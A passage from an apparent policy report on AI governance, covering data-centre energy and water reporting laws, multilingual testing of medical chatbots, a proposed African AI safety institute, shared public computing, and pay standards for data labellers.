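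The scheme sets no minimum performance. The European Commission plans to propose minimum standards in the second quarter of 2027, after a consultation that closes on 14 December, according to its *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026). The Irish Times' *EU plans energy standards for data centres* (2026) reports that the EU's data centre capacity is expected to grow from 12 gigawatts in 2025 to 28 in 2030. EU laws often take two years to negotiate, so developers may have chosen the sites and cooling systems for much of that growth before any standard applies. The Commission intends the standards to cover existing data centres too, but changing those will cost more.

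American states have recently gone further on water. New Jersey now requires data centres to report their energy use, water sources and peak daily water use to the state twice a year (Nieto-Munoz, 2026, *New NJ law requires data centers to report water and energy use*). Han and colleagues most wanted operators to report this peak figure. California's governor vetoed a water reporting bill in 2025 but signed two in 2026 (Kiparsky, 2026, *Next steps towards clarity on data center water use*).

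Federal proposals are broader but are not yet law. One bill would make AI data centres above 50 megawatts report their environmental footprint every year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). Edwards's *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water* (2026) describes another bill, which would require reports on energy, water, ownership and any costs that might be passed on to other electricity customers. Missing or misleading reports could bring fines of up to $1 million a day. The ownership records could also help officials identify companies that are assembling enough computing power to train advanced models.

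It is too early to know whether the new state laws will reduce water use. They will probably help most where a water authority can still refuse a connection or change its terms. None of these laws and bills is mainly about wildlife, but a planner who knows a site's peak water use can at least ask an ecologist how that use would affect the nearest stream.

### Tests in more languages and an African institute

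Adams and colleagues found that governments increasingly recognise the need for AI in local languages but do not require developers to provide it. Without a new law, a health ministry could start by refusing to buy any medical chatbot that hasn't passed a test in its patients' languages.

A first round of tests could be cheap. If two clinicians each spent 20 days on a language at $200 a day, it would cost $8,000 per language, or $200,000 for the 25 African languages that Segun and colleagues want to cover. The staffing and pay figures are invented, and the real cost would be higher because someone has to design the test, resolve disagreements between the clinicians and repeat the work when a new model comes out. But even ten times as much would be a small expense for a large AI company.

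The experiment with Zulu and Scots Gaelic showed that language tests can find serious weaknesses. There is less evidence that publishing the results makes companies fix those weaknesses, particularly for languages with few paying customers. Testers should keep some questions secret so that developers can't train a model to pass. They should also publish a separate result for each language, because a good average could hide a dangerous failure in Tigrinya.

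A regional institute could run such tests, but it is still a proposal. Before the Paris summit of February 2025, Podar and colleagues wanted governments in the Global North to study the obstacles to safety institutes in the South within six months and plan to set them up within two years. They argue that weak regulation in one country endangers others. Their example is from 2008, when Chinese manufacturers contaminated baby milk with melamine, harming more than 300,000 children and leading 24 countries to impose bans. The comparison is fair for products that cross borders, such as a chatbot that helps people write malicious software, but weaker for a welfare algorithm that harms only one country's citizens. In that case, concern for those citizens is the better reason to help.

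An institute could also investigate incidents that outsiders now learn about from AI companies. For example, Segun and colleagues cite OpenAI's own account of banning a group that had used ChatGPT to write comments and articles aimed at influencing Ghana's presidential election. An independent investigator could ask how many voters saw this material.

A staff of 30 at $100,000 each would cost $3 million a year, or about $55,000 for each of the African Union's 55 members. Many could afford that, but governments are often late with contributions to shared bodies, so foreign donors would probably pay much of the bill at first. The donors might then want tests for biological weapons while African governments want tests of medical advice, so a founding agreement could reserve part of the budget for each. Finding trained evaluators is harder than raising $3 million, and if the institute hired them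 all from African universities, nobody would be left to train more. It might do better to start with a few people inside one of Africa's existing computer incident response teams, and to offer fellowships.

### Shared computers

Governments are not yet obliged to build the public computing facility that the civil society coalitions want, or the shared regional computers that the World Bank recommends. A modest version would be affordable. A thousand advanced AI processors would cost very roughly $30 million and draw about 1.5 megawatts with cooling. At 0.4 kg of CO2 per kilowatt-hour, running them would emit around 5,000 tonnes a year, a tiny fraction of AI's total. A thousand processors would be enough to adapt open models to local languages and test them, but far too few to train a frontier model. The capability risk is therefore small, although the operators should still check who uses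 the machines and for what.

The computers could easily be underused. Researchers need reliable electricity, data in their languages and engineers who can keep the system running, and the processors will be out of date in about five years. Renting time in an existing data centre would avoid some of this waste, but the owner could raise its prices or cut off access. A development bank could begin by renting, then pay for a data centre once enough research teams have shown they would use it.

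### Pay and conditions for data workers

Few countries have rules that protect data workers from the systems that manage them. Adams and colleagues found that only 39 of 135 countries protect workers in their AI policies. One exception is Uruguay, which gave platform workers the right to organise against those systems. Standards for data work could set minimum pay by the hour instead of by the task, limit time spent on violent material, provide counselling and let workers challenge bad ratings from software.

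Better pay for data labellers would add little to the cost of a large AI model. If a project needed a million hours of labelling, raising pay from $2 to $4 an hour would cost an extra $2 million. A company might still move the work to a country with lower wages, or replace the workers with AI sooner. If only Kenya required higher pay, Kenyans could therefore lose jobs. Rules for the companies that buy the labels would be harder to avoid, because the same standards would apply to suppliers in every country.

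It is uncertain how much such standards would improve workers' lives, because buyers rarely know what happens several contractors down the chain. Unannounced inspections and a way for workers to complain directly to the AI company would help. These measures could also improve safety filters, since a rested worker who can question a confusing instruction will probably label a threat more accurately than one rushing to finish a hundred more examples before a shift ends.
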